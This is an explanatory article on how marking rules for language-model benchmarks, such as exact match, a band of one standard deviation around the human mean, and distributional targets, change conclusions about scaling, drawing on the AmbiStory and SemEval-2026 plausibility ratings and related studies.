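# Exact match or within one standard deviation of the human mean: how the accuracy metric changes conclusions about language-model scaling

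## Two ways to mark an answer when people disagree

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Many items have one right answer, such as a date or the result of a sum, and are simple to mark. Some benchmarks instead ask for a judgment, such as how acceptable a behaviour is or how well a meaning of a word fits a story. People disagree about these items even when they answer carefully, so whoever runs the benchmark has to decide which of a model's answers count as correct.

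Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals a single reference answer. A tolerance band accepts any answer within a range around the reference. The range can be one standard deviation either side of the average human answer, which makes the band wider where people disagree more. Researchers plot scores against model size to see whether larger models do better, and the marking rule affects the shape of that plot as well as how high the scores are.

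### Five ratings of one item

*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) reprints a story in which John, who has saved money for months, tells his girlfriend that he will give her a ring. The last sentence mentions jewelry. Raters judged how plausible it is, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "ring" here means a characteristic sound, and their average rating was 1. The story comes from a dataset of short ambiguous stories that Gehring and Roth published in *AmbiStory* (2025), with at least five raters for every item. *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Islam and Erana, 2026) describes the scale, on which 1 means the meaning is implausible, 2 that it is less plausible than the alternatives, 3 that it is one of several equally plausible meanings, 4 that it is the more plausible one, and 5 that it is the only plausible one.

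Raters disagree on other items. Islam and Erana found that on 17 to 18 percent of the items they examined, at least one person answered 1 and another answered 5. They also give a milder example, an item rated 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

The human mean is the average of these ratings. They add up to 17, and 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far individual ratings typically lie from that mean, and it takes four steps:

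1. Subtract the mean from each rating: −1.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6, 1.6.
2. Square each difference: 1.96, 0.16, 0.16, 0.36, 2.56.
3. Average the squares: 5.20 divided by 5 is 1.04.
4. Take the square root: about 1.02.

(Statisticians often divide by one less than the number of ratings when the raters stand in for a larger population. That gives 1.14 here and changes none of the verdicts below.)

Exact match needs a single reference answer. A model that answers in whole numbers can never give the mean of 3.4, so the evaluator can round the mean or use the most common rating, both of which give 3 here. Within-SD accuracy uses the unrounded mean and counts an answer as correct if it is at most one SD away, so answers from 2.38 to 4.42 are correct on this item. Suppose three models answer 3, 4 and 2.

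| Model's answer | Distance from the mean | Exact match | Within one SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | correct | correct |
| 4 | 0.6 | wrong | correct |
| 2 | 1.4 | wrong | wrong |

The answer 4 is correct under the one-standard-deviation rule but wrong under exact match, because it is slightly further from the human mean than 3 is. The answer 2 is wrong under both rules, even though one of the five people gave it. Islam and Erana raise this as a shortcoming of the band, since it can mark an answer wrong even when a human rater chose it.

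The other example has the ratings 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.0, close to the first item's, but the SD is 1.67, so the band runs from 1.33 to 4.67. An answer of 2 now counts as correct, although no rater gave it. Exact match also has problems on this item, because the rounded mean is 3, which no rater chose, and 1 and 4 tie for the most common rating.

At the other extreme, all the raters agree, so the SD is zero and the band would shrink to a single point. SemEval, a series of shared evaluation tasks in which teams work on the same language problem, built a 2026 competition on these stories and counted any answer within one point of the mean as correct, however small the SD. The stated aim was to allow for some items having a clearer consensus than others, which is the same concern or close to it. In one of Gehring and Roth's stories, a woman at the end of a hard week "took three shots",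 and every rater gave a 3 to the meaning "a small drink of liquor". Five models answered 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2. Only one of them is right by exact match, but all five are right under the one-point minimum.

Exact match can also mislead, because it marks down answers that a reasonable person might give. In a rating task with 69 test cases, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) identifies 14 where a second rater could sensibly have chosen a different point, usually the next one along, and estimates that exact match cannot usefully rise above 87 to 90 percent. The best model in a comparison could reach that ceiling and appear to have stopped improving. The estimate is rough because one author picked out the doubtful cases alone, though the author did so before running any model.

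### Order and distance

Both rules mark each answer as either right or wrong. Papers often report accuracy alongside two other measures that keep more of the information.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), measures how closely the model's ordering of the items matches the human one. The evaluator ranks the items from lowest to highest by human mean, ranks them again by the model's answers, and compares the two rankings. If no items tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For example, if a model orders four items as people do but swaps the middle two, the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and a value near 0 means that the model's order has little to do with the human one. Ties are frequent on a five-point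 scale, so tied items share the average of their ranks, and the evaluator computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Since only order matters, a model can have a ρ of 1 even when all its answers are wrong under both accuracy rules. If the human means on three items are 1, 2 and 3 and the model answers 3, 4 and 5, ρ is 1 although every answer is two points too high.

Mean absolute error, by contrast, ignores order. The absolute error of an answer is its distance from the reference, and the evaluator averages these distances over all items. With the human mean as reference, the three answers in the table have absolute errors of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4. Because there is no threshold, the answers 3 and 4 get nearly the same score, as they should. Lower is better, but a model that answers in whole numbers usually can't reach zero. On an item with a mean of 3.4, its lowest possible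 error is 0.4.

The two measures can give different results for which model is closer to people. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its successor GPT-5 against the judgments of 555 people. GPT-5 had the higher correlation with the human averages but also the larger mean absolute error, 0.81 against 0.68. Its answers matched the differences between situations more closely but were further from the actual values. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs an ordering or a value.

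### From a score to a claim about scale

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and differ mainly in size. Size usually means the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Meta's Llama 3 family includes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A scaling trend is the direction in which a score changes as models get larger or are trained with more computing power. Comparing models within a family makes the effect of size easier to see because most other things stay the same. Models from different developers also differ in training data and methods, so a gap between the scores of a small and a large model may come as much from those differences as from size.

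When scores have risen steadily with model size, people extend the trend to forecast when models will reach a certain level, often a human one. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the same capability scale as models. It puts skilled generalists at 1.54, just below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and domain experts at 2.54, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any extrapolation of the model trend on this scale is therefore also a prediction about when models will overtake these groups.

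Scaling trends also help people decide which model to buy or run. Large models generally cost more per answer, so a flat or falling trend is a reason to choose a small one. Islam and Erana averaged the answers of the three weakest models in their experiments and got a combined score (the average of within-SD accuracy and ρ) of 0.812 on their development data, about the same as the 0.81 of their best single model. Someone with a limited budget might reasonably conclude that several cheap models can replace a better one, but that conclusion depends on the metric. An average of several answers is often a fraction such as 3.3, which can fall within one standard deviation of the human mean but can never equal a whole-number reference unless the evaluator rounds it first.

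Some papers also make general claims about how model size affects ability. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) concluded from tests on five cognitive tasks that "bigger is not always better". On the ambiguous stories, Gehring and Roth described their models' scores as "roughly scaling with model size", while Wu and colleagues concluded that "prompt design matters more than model scale". Wu and colleagues based this on GPT-4o reaching a ρ of 0.731 and the newer GPT-5.2 only 0.717 with the same instructions. This is weak evidence about scale, because the difference was not statistically significant by their own test and the two models come from different generations, so the comparison does not isolate size. Gehring and Roth's comparison has the same weakness, because their models came from four developers.

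Claims that a model has reached human level carry the most weight in public, and they also depend on which people the model is compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that a single human average hides wide variation between populations and skills, and is often based on a convenience sample. The model size at which scores cross "the human average" may be quite different for different groups of participants.

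### A band around answers and a band around people

The phrase "within one standard deviation of the human mean" turns up in two kinds of study and means different things in them.

So far the band has been item-level, meaning the evaluator draws a separate one around the human answers to each item. Its width depends on the SD of those few ratings, which reflects how much people disagree about that item. The model's score is the share of its answers that fall inside their bands.

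A score-level band is applied only after the answers have been marked. The researcher compares the model's total score with the mean and SD of people's total scores. This SD measures how much people differ in their performance on the whole test. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests of reasoning about emotions. Each item had a correct answer, fixed in advance by experts or psychological theory, so no item needed a band. The models averaged 81 percent correct and the people in the original validation studies averaged 56 percent, which put the models more than one SD above the human mean.

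When the band is set around the human mean for a single plausibility rating, an answer far above the mean is as wrong as one far below it. On a test total, though, a score far above the mean is a success, and some studies use only the lower edge of the band as a pass mark. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) does this for a task in which people and models learn logical rules from examples. GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma all scored above the pass mark, one standard deviation below the human mean, on the simpler class of rules. The study warns that this mark can be generous. On many rules, most people did well and a few did badly, and those few low scores reduce the mean and increase the standard deviation, both of which lower the pass mark.

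A score-level comparison also doesn't have to reward high totals. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tasks for comparing models with people, takes the distance between a model's score and the human mean, in either direction, and divides it by the SD across people. A value of 0.5 means the model is half an SD from the human mean, and any value up to 1 is within the band. Unlike a pass mark, this value shows how far the model is from the mean.

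Success by one band is weak evidence of success by the other. Suppose people average 60 correct answers on a test of 100 factual questions, with an SD of 10. A model that gets 58 right is well within one SD of the human mean, yet it may have failed questions that nearly everyone finds easy and passed those that most people get wrong. Similarly, knowing that a model's plausibility ratings fall inside the item-level band 80 percent of the time doesn't tell us where the model ranks among human raters. To find that out, the evaluator would have to mark people by the same rule and look at the spread of their scores.

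Only the item-level band is a direct alternative to exact match, since both are rules for marking a single answer. A researcher can therefore collect answers from a small and a large model once, mark them by both rules, and plot a line of score against model size for each rule. If one line rises while the other falls, the same answers support opposite conclusions about scale.

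## Deciding what the model's answer should be compared with

Before choosing a marking rule, an evaluator has to choose a target to compare the model's answers with. The target can be a single correct label, the human mean or the whole spread of human answers. These are much the same when everyone agrees on an item, but they can be completely different when people disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, includes an example. Four people rated, from −5 to 5, how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are the same question. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5.

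A single label must be either yes or no, but the four people are split evenly between the two. Their mean rating is 1.25, a weak yes that none of them gave. The full distribution keeps every answer by giving each of the four ratings a probability of one quarter.

To compare a model with a spread, the evaluator needs the model's probability for every possible rating and a way to measure how far apart two spreads are. For rating scales, Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move along the scale to turn the model's spread into the human one. Suppose one model puts all its probability on 1, and another puts half on −2 and half on 4. Both average 1, so both are 0.25 from the human mean. To reach the four human ratings, the first model's probability must move 4, 2, 3 and 4 points, an average of 3.25. The second model's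 must move 1, 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.75. The second model is therefore much closer to the human spread, even though the two are equally close to the human mean.

Measuring the spread of human answers takes more raters. If one of five raters changes their answer, a fifth of the probability moves. For this reason, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on predicting how a group's answers are distributed, includes only datasets with many participants.

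### Human-level and human-like

The right target depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish two claims that people often confuse. A human-level model is at least as accurate as people, while a human-like model gives the answers that people give, with similar doubts, mistakes and variation across a population. A model that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can therefore be human-level without being human-like, and a less accurate model can be human-like if it makes mistakes where people do.

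Testing whether a model answers like people requires people's answers, but many benchmarks on social or moral reasoning have only an official label for each item. Ying and colleagues checked the labels of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and what other people believe. They drew 30 random items from each and recruited 117 people online, who set a slider from 0 to 100 for each answer option and then rated their own confidence. They collected 2,685 trials, about ten per item.

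Participants agreed with the official label 69.7 percent of the time on average. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88 percent, and lowest on a task that involves telling socially supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, at 45 percent, where guessing would give 50. A model that answered this task as people do would be marked wrong more often than not.

Participants gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average rating of 69.4, where 100 means definitely supportive, with an SD of 21.6. The official label is "unsupportive", which corresponds to 0 on the slider and is more than three SDs below the human mean. Under exact match with that label, only "unsupportive" is correct, but a band of one SD around the human mean would run from 47.8 to 91.0 and exclude it.

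Ying and colleagues picked subjective tasks that they thought most needed human data, so the 69.7 percent is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The figures for individual tasks are rough because each task had thirty items. It's unclear whether agreement on social support is really worse than chance, but it is plainly too low for the labels to stand in for human opinion.

The human mean would be a better target for the remark about her art, but it doesn't work for every item. On some of the irony and fantasy items, participants split between the two ends of the slider and were confident in their answers, so the mean falls in the middle, where few people answered. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with the whole spread of human answers.

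### How AmbiStory was built

Gehring and Roth compared each model's rating with the human mean and used the spread of human ratings only to decide how much error to allow. They had reason to expect people to disagree, because they designed their stories to be ambiguous.

Gehring and Roth began with 729 pairs of word meanings from a collection of puns, because a pun word has two distinct meanings that can fit the same sentence. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence in which both meanings were possible, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three preceding sentences that left the meaning open. In one story a couple's garden is producing less and less fruit, "so they went out for a date". Two more crowdworkers then each wrote an ending that favoured one of the meanings. In one ending the couple goes to a restaurant, and in the other they go to a supermarket. Gehring and Roth also kept a version with no ending.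 With two meanings to rate in each of the three versions, each story gave six items, and the 633 stories gave 3,798.

With at least five raters per item, this came to 19,049 judgments. (This is the paper's figure; Gehring and Roth's abstract in the online conference record gives 19,701.) Each rater saw only one of the two meanings, and never saw two versions of the same story. Adding an ending moved a meaning's average rating by about 0.8 points, so the endings affected how people read the word, but they did not significantly reduce disagreement between raters.

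Gehring and Roth measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within items with the amount that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For ratings like these, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and ratings unrelated to the item give about 0. AmbiStory's alpha is 0.506, so two ratings of the same item differ about half as much, in squared points, as two random ratings. Gehring and Roth consider this reasonable for a task that relies on people's own intuitions, though it would suggest careless raters or unclear instructions if each item had one right answer.

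The average SD of an item is 0.946. About half of all ratings are 1 or 5, and only 15 percent are 3, the least common rating, so people usually lean clearly towards or against a meaning. Averaging hides this, because only 30 percent of the human means in the test set round to 1 or 5, while 24 percent round to 3. A model that reproduced every mean perfectly would therefore give ratings closer to the middle of the scale than individual people usually do.

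Some of the disagreement comes from rare meanings. When a story described hotel blankets as "pretty lousy", every rater gave the meaning "very bad" a 5, but they gave "infested with lice" a mixture of 2s and 3s. Other disagreement may have little to do with the stories, yet it widens a one-SD band just as much as real ambiguity does. The word with the highest average SD, 1.59, was "identities", whose abstract and mathematical definitions may have confused people.

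Gehring and Roth use the one-SD rule because people agree more on some items than on others, and also because the task has no gold standard, meaning no set of answers known to be correct. The organisers of the SemEval competition add that tests of word meaning usually assume one correct sense, which isn't always realistic.

The one-standard-deviation rule accepts a wider range of answers when people disagree more, but it doesn't measure whether a model reproduces that disagreement, because the model gives only one rating per item. A high score is therefore evidence that the model gives typical human answers, which is one part of being human-like in Ying and colleagues' terms, but not that its answers would vary as people's do.

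### How the target affects the benefit of size

The choice of target can change how much larger models seem to improve, even if the marking rule stays the same. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) tested how well versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could judge whether one sentence follows from another. Many of the sentences were odd, such as "The ball kicked the boy", and some came with other statements that readers had to remember. Three people answered each of the 7,680 items as a yes-or-no question, and the majority was right on 86.6 percent of them. Asami and Sugawara compared the models' answers with the correct answers and, separately, with the majority's answers.

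| Model | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| BERT-large | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Gain, in points | 4.2 | 2.4 |

(The paper gives the smaller gain as 2.3, probably because of rounding.)

The larger model did better on both measures, but it gained 4.2 points when the target was the correct answer and only 2.4 when the target was the majority's answer. Because each item has only two possible answers, a correct answer always raises accuracy, but it lowers agreement with people on items where the majority was wrong. The larger model gained 3.3 points of accuracy from items that the majority got right and 0.9 points from items that the majority got wrong. The accuracy gain is the sum of these two numbers, and the agreement gain is the difference between them.

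These targets eventually conflict, because a model that answered everything correctly would agree with the majority of people on only 86.6 percent of the items. A model that already agreed with the majority more often than that would have to become less human-like to become fully accurate. BERT-base and BERT-large are only one pair of small, old models, and they differ in more than their number of layers, so they are weak evidence about scaling. But the arithmetic applies to any two models on any yes-or-no test.

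The direction of the trend can also change in research on word prediction. Developers train language models to predict the next word, and researchers can compare those predictions with the words people guess or with the time people take to read.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with people's guesses. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who choose it to fill in a missing word. Their data had at least 100 responses to each of 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for which people's top answers were "hive" and "swarm". They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Larger models were generally better at ranking the words by how often people had guessed them.

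The best model still did not match human responses closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.49. When three-quarters of people had chosen a word, the model typically gave that word a probability of only about 0.25. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, a forerunner of this study, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) also found that the benefit of model size shrank quickly beyond 410 million parameters.

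Larger models have often done worse when the comparison is with human reading times. These studies use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a word. Unexpected words have high surprisal, and people tend to read them more slowly. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) measured how much surprisal from 17 models in three families helped to predict reading times in two collections of English texts. Within each family, surprisal helped steadily less as the models grew.

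Larger models were too good at predicting some words, particularly names, because they had learned from far more text than any person reads. Their surprisal was therefore low at words where human readers slowed down. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that the effect was strongest for the rarest words. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same trend when comparing surprisal with brain scans instead of reading times.

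Jacobs and Grobol suggest that guessing a word depends more on meaning and wider context, which larger models capture better, while reading speed depends more on which words usually occur together. In their data, the correlation between Pythia's predictions and simple statistics of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. The explanation is plausible, but the guesses and the reading times come from different sentences and different people, so some other difference between the materials could be responsible.

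Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about that in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*. They trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text and compared them with eye-tracking data from people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time after controlling for word length and frequency. Higher numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a column because they also depend on the amount of data.

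| Parameters | Novel | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2,219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2,506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2,610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,642 | 396 | 28 |

Every increase in model size helped for the novel, but the largest model was the worst for the encyclopedia passages, and a medium-sized model was the best for the news. Zhu and colleagues could not explain the difference. The novel was the only story among the texts, so they could not separate the effect of genre from the effects of the novel's other features. They warn against drawing conclusions about scale from a single collection of texts.

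Larger models can look better when compared with human answers, even when the target is the whole spread. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas and other choices. A score of 100 meant predicting the distribution of people's answers perfectly, and 0 meant doing no better than giving every option the same probability. Scores generally rose with the logarithm of model size. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions, the score was −12.0 at 3 billion parameters and 27.6 at 72 billion. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

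Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them on questions where people were divided. The result of comparing a large model with this training to a small one without it therefore depends partly on how many divisive questions the benchmark contains.

### When exact match is still the right choice

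Ying and colleagues limit their advice to benchmarks meant to measure human likeness. They point out that copying human errors may be counterproductive on tasks with an objective answer, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or predicting the structure of a protein. For these tasks, the evaluator should compare the model's answer with the correct one or use an automatic check, such as running the program. A band around the human mean could accept wrong answers. If people estimate 17 × 24 in their heads and their answers average 400 with an SD of 15, a band of one SD would accept 390, although the product is 408.

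A question can have a right answer even when people disagree about it. Some of Asami and Sugawara's participants misread sentences whose meaning was clear. A developer whose model extracts facts from documents should use the correct readings as the target, while a researcher who wants to predict which sentences people will misunderstand should use the human answers, including the mistakes.

People may disagree because an item is ambiguous or because some of them made a mistake, and it can be hard to tell which. One option is to ask them. For VariErr, a dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues included in their competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. An evaluator can then drop the labels judged invalid. Exact match is a fair rule for an item with only one label left, but if several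 are left, it will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

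## Setting the width of the band and finding what guessing earns

An evaluator who has chosen the human mean as the target must also decide how wide a band around it counts as correct. If the band is too narrow, sensible answers count as wrong. If it is too wide, a model can score fairly well without understanding the question, and weak and strong models get similar scores.

### The AmbiStory rule and its minimum

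Gehring and Roth count an answer *a* as correct if

|a − m| ≤ max(1, SD)

where m is the human mean and max(1, SD) is either one point or the item's SD, whichever is larger. The vertical bars mean that only the distance counts, not its direction. SemEval uses the same rule in its competition. The band can't extend much more than two points either side of the mean, because the SD of ratings from 1 to 5 is largest when half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, and even then it is about 2.

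The one-point minimum sets the width of the band more often than the SD does. Wu and colleagues counted 510 items with an SD below 1 among the 930 in the test set (55 percent), and on these items an answer counts as correct if it is within one point of the human mean.

Without the minimum, the rule would be much stricter, amounting to exact match with the most common rating on about a third of the test items. Islam and Erana report that all the raters agreed on about 10 percent of the items and that their ratings were at most one point apart on another 22 percent. If the ratings are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, for example, the mean is 4.2 and the SD is 0.4, so a band of one SD on either side of the mean would run from 3.8 to 4.6, and 4 would be the only correct whole number.

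Several later papers leave the minimum out when they describe the rule. Wu and colleagues and Islam and Erana both write only that an answer must fall within one standard deviation of the human mean. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026), in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, write "within at least one standard deviation", which applies "at least" to the standard deviation instead of to the original minimum of one point on the rating scale. Read literally, their version puts no upper limit on how far an answer can be from the mean.

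These descriptions probably did not affect the scores, because the organisers had published a scoring script, as Gehring (2025) told the teams in *Submission website and evaluation code are now online*. But anyone who rebuilt the metric from one of the later papers would get lower scores and might blame the model.

Wu and colleagues also left out the minimum when they trained one of their models with an extra penalty of max(0, |error| − SD), which is zero for errors within the raters' SD. On an item where everyone agreed, this penalised even an error of half a point, which would have counted as correct under the competition's rule. Accuracy rose from 0.757 to 0.767 on the development data but fell from 0.676 to 0.659 on the test data. Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting. The mismatch with the metric may have contributed, but they changed other parts of the training objective at the same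 time, so its effect can't be isolated.

### Spread between people and uncertainty about the mean

The standard deviation is easy to confuse with the standard error of the mean, which is the SD divided by the square root of the number of raters:

SE = SD / √n

Asking more people gives a better estimate of the SD but doesn't make the SD itself smaller. The standard error describes how far the raters' average is likely to be from the average of everyone the evaluator could have asked, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows.

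The item with ratings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 has a mean of 3.4, an estimated population SD of 1.14 and a standard error of 0.51. If a hundred raters disagreed to the same extent, the SD would still be about 1.14, but the standard error would be 0.11.

A band based on the SD supports the claim that the model's answer is about as close to the average as one person's answer typically is. A band based on the standard error instead supports the claim that the model's answer could be the population's true average. For that claim, statisticians usually want a range that would contain the true average in 95 percent of samples. With five raters, this range extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from 1.98 to 4.82.

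This range is wider than the one-SD band, even though the standard error is smaller than the SD, because five ratings give only a rough estimate of the population's average. With a hundred raters, the range would shrink to between 3.17 and 3.63, and no whole-number answer would fit. Adding raters would therefore make a benchmark that used a standard-error band harder, even though the questions had not changed. Such a band is a reasonable way to test whether a model's answers differ from public opinion on average, but an odd way to mark individual answers.

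### How much five raters can tell about disagreement

An SD estimated from only five raters has a large sampling error. If human answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a true SD of σ, and s is the SD of n sampled answers, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five raters, this quantity lies between 0.71 and 9.49 in 90 percent of samples. Dividing these limits by 4 and taking square roots gives a range for s of 0.42 to 1.54 times the true SD. The table gives the corresponding ranges for larger groups.

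| Raters per item | Standard error ÷ SD | Estimated SD ÷ true SD, in 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.42 to 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 to 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.73 to 1.26 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.83 to 1.16 |

If AmbiStory's average SD of 0.946 were an item's true SD, an estimate from five raters would usually fall between 0.40 and 1.46. Two items on which the public disagreed equally could therefore easily get different bands.

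The one-point minimum keeps low SD estimates from making the band too narrow, because every estimate below 1 becomes 1, but high estimates can still make it too wide. On an item with a true SD of 0.946, there is about a 35 percent chance that five raters will produce an SD above 1 and therefore too wide a band.

The normal model is only a rough guide, since half of AmbiStory's ratings are at the ends of the scale. The sampling error can be worse for an item that splits people into two groups. Suppose 80 percent of the population would answer 5 and 20 percent would answer 1, which gives a true SD of 1.6. Five random raters would all answer 5 in 33 percent of samples (0.8 to the fifth power), and the item would then get the narrowest possible band.

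This affects a model's total score less than it affects whether a single answer is marked correct. Every model is scored against the same bands, and over 930 items the errors from bands that are too wide and too narrow partly cancel out. It matters more when a researcher sorts items by their SD and reports results separately for "clear" and "ambiguous" ones, since many items would change groups if five other people had rated them.

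Is it worth varying the band at all, given so few raters? A fixed band of one point would be simpler and would give the same verdicts on more than half of the items. The best argument for the variable band is that divided items are harder to predict. Wu and colleagues found a mean absolute error of 0.96 on items with an SD of at least 1, against 0.77 on the rest. The mean is also less certain on the divided items. If five raters have an SD of 1.6, the standard error is about 0.7, so an answer a full point from the measured mean could be very close to the true one. I.e. some of the extra tolerance only makes up for having so few raters. (Benchmarks in chemistry and engineering also use tolerances, but for numerical answers that don't depend on people's opinions.)

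### Human answers outside the band

Islam and Erana object to the band because even a wide one can exclude answers that people gave. The table applies the AmbiStory rule to their two examples and to a third set of ratings. It uses population SDs, which are calculated with the number of raters as the divisor.

| Ratings | Mean | SD | Band | Correct whole numbers | Raters outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
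| 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 1.02 | 2.38 to 4.42 | 3, 4 | 2 of 5 |
| 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 to 4.67 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 1.96 | 0.64 to 4.56 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 of 5 |

Islam and Erana write that the band excludes "ratings such as 1, 2, and 5", but this list combines the two examples. The band excludes 2 only for the first set of ratings. For the second set, it excludes 1 and 5, so three of the five raters would fail a test meant to measure agreement with people.

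The third set also shows the opposite fault. The answers 2, 3 and 4 count as correct even though nobody gave them, and 5, which two people gave, counts as wrong. A model that answers 4 gets credit because the raters disagreed so strongly, but the two people who leaned the same way would be marked wrong because their answer was more extreme.

This happens whenever raters split between two answers. Suppose a share p of them give one answer and the rest give another, D points away. The mean is (1 − p)D from the first answer, and the SD is D√(p(1 − p)). The first answer is therefore within one SD of the mean only if 1 − p ≤ √(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p ≥ ½. So the more common answer always counts as correct, and the less common one counts as wrong unless the one-point minimum widens the band enough to include it.

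On these three items, the band within one SD of the mean contains 60, 40 and 60 percent of human answers, less than the roughly 68 percent expected in a normal distribution.

One alternative is to accept any answer that at least two raters gave. For the ratings 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, only 1 and 4 would then be correct, which seems closer to what people think about the story. But this rule would make 3 the only correct answer for the ratings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, where the one-SD band sensibly allows a 4 as well. With so few raters, neither rule is clearly better on every item.

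### What guessing earns

A guessing baseline is the score that random answers or a single constant answer would get. Under exact match on a five-point scale, a model that picks whole numbers at random is right 20 percent of the time, no matter how the human answers are distributed.

Ties aside, exact match with the rounded mean is equivalent to a band of half a point either side of the unrounded mean. AmbiStory's band extends at least one point either side, so it is at least twice as wide. If the mean is 3.4, both 3 and 4 are within one point. If it is exactly 3, then 2, 3 and 4 are. Even a mean of 1, at the end of the scale, allows 1 and 2. At least two of the five possible answers are therefore correct on every item, and random guessing earns at least 40 percent.

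The published figure is higher because some means are whole numbers and some bands are wider than the minimum. Gehring and Roth report 45.4 percent for random answers, or about 2.3 correct answers per item. A system that always answers 4 gets 55.8 percent.

| Strategy | Exact match with the rounded mean | Within-SD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random whole number | 20% | 45.4% |
| Always 4 | 24.0% | 55.8% |

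The 24.0 percent is the share of human means in the test set that round to 4. The higher figure comes mainly from items whose means round to other numbers. Another 18.3 percent round to 5, all of them within one point of 4, which brings the total to 42.3 percent. The remaining 13.5 points must come from means between 3 and 3.5 and from lower means with wide bands.

Choosing at random between 2 and 4 also scores at least 50 percent on average, whatever the human ratings are, because every mean from 1 to 3 is within one point of 2 and every mean from 3 to 5 is within one point of 4. More importantly, a model that could only distinguish meanings above the middle of the plausibility scale from those below it could score 100 percent by answering 4 for those above and 2 for those below. Under exact match, the same answers could score at most 45.8 percent, the share of means that round to 2 or 4.

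Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came close to answering this way. Gehring and Roth found that 99 percent of its answers were 2 or 4, and its within-SD accuracy was 66 to 69 percent. The model evidently had some ability to choose the right side of the scale. But the metric did not reward it for using the rest of the scale, and the score would not show a user whether the model can tell "slightly implausible" from "impossible".

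The floor depends on the length of the scale as well as the width of the band. On a seven-point scale, the same one-point minimum would guarantee random answers only a 29 percent chance of being counted correct (two in seven). A slider from 0 to 100 doesn't necessarily lower the floor if the band grows with the scale. In the study by Ying and colleagues, the remark about a woman's art had a one-SD band from 47.8 to 91.0, so a random point on the slider would fall inside it 43 percent of the time.

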